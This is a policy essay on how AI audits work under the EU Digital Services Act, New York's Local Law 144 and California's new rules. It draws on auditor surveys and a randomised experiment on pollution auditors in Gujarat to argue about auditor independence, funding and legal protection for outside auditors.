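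In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against companies that EY and KPMG had audited. It found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data, and that Meta's two platforms had made it needlessly hard for users to report illegal content. These findings don't prove that the auditors missed anything, because the companies had the right to reply and the first audits covered an earlier period. A fair comparison would match an auditor's conclusion on one duty with the Commission's final decision on the same duty for the same period. If the Commission takes two years to reach each decision, the auditor will have been paid for two more reports before anyone can make that comparison.

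## Evidence on auditors, their incentives and their influence

Large platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them under the Digital Services Act, and New York employers do the same under Local Law 144. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on whether this changes what auditors report comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Evidence on AI auditors so far comes mostly from asking them about their work.

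### What auditors said in a survey

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) listed 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on AI audits or closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 replies to an anonymous survey. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most of the 152 lived in the United States. They ran the survey before New York began enforcing its law, when almost every audit was voluntary.

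About 95 per cent of respondents said the law should require audits, although they disagreed about whether it should cover all AI systems or only high-stakes ones. Eighty-two per cent said disclosure of audit results should be mandatory, and about half of these wanted auditors to release their full code, methods and findings. But of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented disclosure. A law that overrode such agreements would let auditors make the disclosures most of them say they favour, though auditors who support disclosure in an anonymous survey may be less willing to disclose when they could lose a client over it.

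Auditors also rarely showed that they had involved the people a system might harm. Of the 46 who answered the question, 19 called such involvement critical, but only two linked to evidence of it. Confidentiality may explain part of the difference. An internal auditor at a social media company gave another reason. The auditor had sat through many workshops but had never seen the results "translate into model and into code and into data".

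Four in five of the auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made. More than half of the contracted auditors and half of the outside auditors lacked data or technical access they needed, but none of the internal auditors did. These shares are rough because at most 16 people in each category answered. Some interviewees said that company lawyers resist audits because a company can more easily claim ignorance of discrimination it has never measured.

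Software doesn't solve these problems. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed hundreds of audit tools. Many tools helped auditors set standards or evaluate a system, but far fewer helped them discover harms or get anyone to act on the findings. For example, an auditor of hiring software can download a package that calculates a dozen measures of fairness, but she has to find the rejected applicants on her own.

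### How New York's auditors deal with clients

In the second half of 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about Local Law 144 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most of the auditors among them liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly.

Many auditors struggled to get data. The law binds employers, but the software vendor often holds the records, so auditors had to persuade the vendor to release them. Some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access only after early results indicated a problem. If a small first sample had happened to look good, the auditor might never have seen the rest.

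One auditor said the city's guidance had almost nothing on how to sample the data, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, but under the law, nobody is responsible for checking. Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because half the population is. If a client makes the same assumption about the people its software selected, the impact ratio will be 1 regardless of whom the software selects.

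Many of the auditors already had a relationship with the companies they audited. Some also sold advice on preparing for an audit or fixing what it found, and two said that such work paid better than helping with audits. One argued that this closeness improved the result, because clients' records were too poor to audit until she had helped to organise them. She may well be right, but an auditor who has organised a client's data is partly checking her own work. Two interviewees pointed out that in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some early New York audits were even less independent, because another department of the same employer did them.

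Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined. The people who agreed to talk may be more conscientious than the rest, so the interviews show that these practices occur but not how common they are.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the required samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

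Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different audit system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new system made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
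3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very low reading from a polluting plant. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

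Plants under the new system also became cleaner. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at those under the old system. That is about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. Auditors' incentives therefore apparently mattered more than their characters, and the improvement wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

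The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, an assigned auditor can collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. A government that adopted only one of the changes would have little reason to expect the same results.

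### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries. AI auditing has much the same conflict of interest, but it often lacks three things that helped in Gujarat.

The auditors there measured quantities with legal limits, and a second team could measure them again a few days later. A New York bias audit is fairly similar. The city could assign the auditors and have another firm recalculate one audit in five from the original records. That would probably have caught the auditor who used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. A repeat audit would show less about whether a European platform had met its duty to reduce serious risks, because honest auditors can disagree about that. The system might also have changed between the two audits, so the platform would have to keep a copy of the version the first auditor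 examined.

Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters, sometimes by cutting off a plant's electricity. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected to be punished if auditors reported their pollution honestly. New York's law has no penalty for a bad impact ratio, so honest auditors there might produce better reports without causing any change in the software.

Finally, there were plenty of auditors in Gujarat. More of them volunteered for the new system than it could use.

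The experiment also did not solve the problem of missing audits, one of the main problems in New York. In both years, about 30 per cent of the plants under the new system submitted no audit, and better incentives for auditors did not significantly change how many plants took part. Some plants in the scheme avoid audits by claiming that the rules don't cover them, much as New York employers can.

These points make the experiment strong evidence that auditors bias their results when the auditee chooses and pays them, and I see little reason why AI auditors would be different.

 

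It is much weaker evidence that honest AI audits would change the systems themselves, because such change also depends on penalties and on a criterion that measures the right thing.

### Changing who chooses and pays

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compare audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that much depends on the design of the institutions around the audits. Their main proposals concern who may audit, who chooses the auditor and how audits are funded.

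Under public accreditation, an official body decides who is qualified to audit and can expel those who do it badly. California's register of auditors will be a weaker version of this. According to the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, auditors must describe their services, qualifications and procedures, but the law doesn't require the state to test them. Auditors may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months and had a material role there in the subject of the audit. Their reports must disclose material gaps in their evidence or access. Under the law, a reasonable fee is not in itself a conflict of interest, so the auditee can still choose and pay the auditor.

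Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation won't be enough, because the auditors who filed false readings there were all certified. The people Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed ranked accreditation among the three least important of 13 regulatory options. Some may have ranked it low because it could restrict their own businesses.

If a regulator assigned the auditors, they could no longer win clients through a reputation for leniency. The regulator would need to know enough to match auditors to systems, since a specialist in hiring software may be a poor judge of a medical chatbot. Assignment would also be a problem when the auditee is part of the government. For example, if the Home Office picked the auditor of police face recognition, the public would have little reason to consider that auditor independent.

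Under pooled funding, companies pay a levy into a common fund that pays the auditors. This needn't cost much more than the present system. If 200 employers each needed a $20,000 audit, repeating one audit in five at the same price would cost $800,000, or an extra $4,000 per employer. Paying enough for a proper audit may be the larger expense. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying, largely because the old price didn't cover the work.

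Companies also object to inconsistent rules and to the loss of secrecy. The Business Software Alliance argued that California's laws would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Separate state rules would burden a company that sells in 50 states, but a common standard would address that, whoever chose the auditors. Secrecy is a more direct objection to assigning auditors, since the assigned firm might also advise a competitor. Financial auditors manage similar conflicts by accepting confidentiality duties and turning down some clients.

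The shortage of skilled and independent auditors is probably the hardest problem. A regulator could start by assigning auditors for routine measurements, such as impact ratios, which many statisticians could calculate.

### Protecting outside auditors

Outside auditors don't risk losing a client, but the companies they audit can sue them or block their accounts. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier was "probably legal". Despite favourable court rulings, the US computer-crime law "constantly hangs as a specter" over the work.

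*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Such a promise would demand little of a company, but it would depend on the company's goodwill. Legislators could instead void any contract term that forbids such tests, while leaving researchers liable if they leaked personal data. Either way, someone has to decide who is acting in good faith, because a fraudster looking for weaknesses may send much the same queries as a researcher. The EU vets researchers before they can see platforms' internal data, and the first applicants have waited months.

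Even if outside auditors were protected from lawsuits, they would still need access to records to trace a harm to its cause. Birhane and colleagues stress the need for both legal protection and access, and add that companies can easily ignore outside auditors.

Accreditation could harm outside auditors if it made their work illegal. California seems to have avoided this. Its ban on unregistered auditors covers only audits of internal controls, so a journalist who tests a product from the outside probably won't have to register.

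### What happened after audits

Birhane and colleagues also looked at what followed AI audits. They examined 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examples from six other kinds of auditor.

| Auditor | Examples | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Conference papers | Often unclear; sometimes press coverage or changes to a system |
| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | Lawsuits, action by regulators and changes to systems |
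| Civil society | Electronic Frontier Foundation, American Civil Liberties Union | Court victories, press coverage and suspensions of some technologies |
| Government bodies | UK Information Commissioner's Office, NIST | Fines and standards |
| Companies that publish audits of themselves | Google, Facebook | Some changes and promises of more |
| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | Withdrawal of some public algorithms; commercial work mostly confidential |
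| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Mostly unclear |

Journalists' audits had the greatest impact, according to the review. For example, a liver-transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients was abandoned after one such audit. Foxglove, a non-profit that represents people harmed by technology, helped end the use of algorithms that graded British school-leavers and sorted visa applications.

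The audits that led to change tended to name a specific target and make specific demands. *Gender Shades* named specific companies, which then improved their products. The auditors also tended to work with or for the people affected, and worked on finding harms and publicising results as well as on measurement. Academics did less of this. Among academic audits of products and models, 32.5 per cent of abstracts mentioned bias, but only 14 per cent mentioned accountability. According to the review, the features common among audits that led to change matter more than whether the auditor had a contract with the auditee or whether the audit came before or after launch.

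This is plausible, but the review can't prove that these features caused the changes, because it did not compare similar audits with and without them. Its examples are also well known, and an audit often becomes well known because it led to change. Journalists may pick the most shocking cases, which might have led to reform however the journalists presented them.

It is also sometimes unclear what an audit achieved. HireVue stopped using facial analysis after ORCAA's audit, but a privacy group had also filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. The review lists a £17 million fine against Clearview AI, but that figure was provisional, and the British regulator set the final fine at about £7.5 million in 2022. An internal audit that stops a harmful product before launch may leave no public record, so the review probably underestimates what internal auditors achieve.

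A regulator could directly test one of these features, publicity. It could audit a few dozen sellers of hiring software, send each its results, and choose at random which companies to name immediately and which to name three months later. If the first group fixed more of its faults in those three months, publicity would be the likely reason. The delay would keep the results from some applicants, but most applicants currently never learn them.
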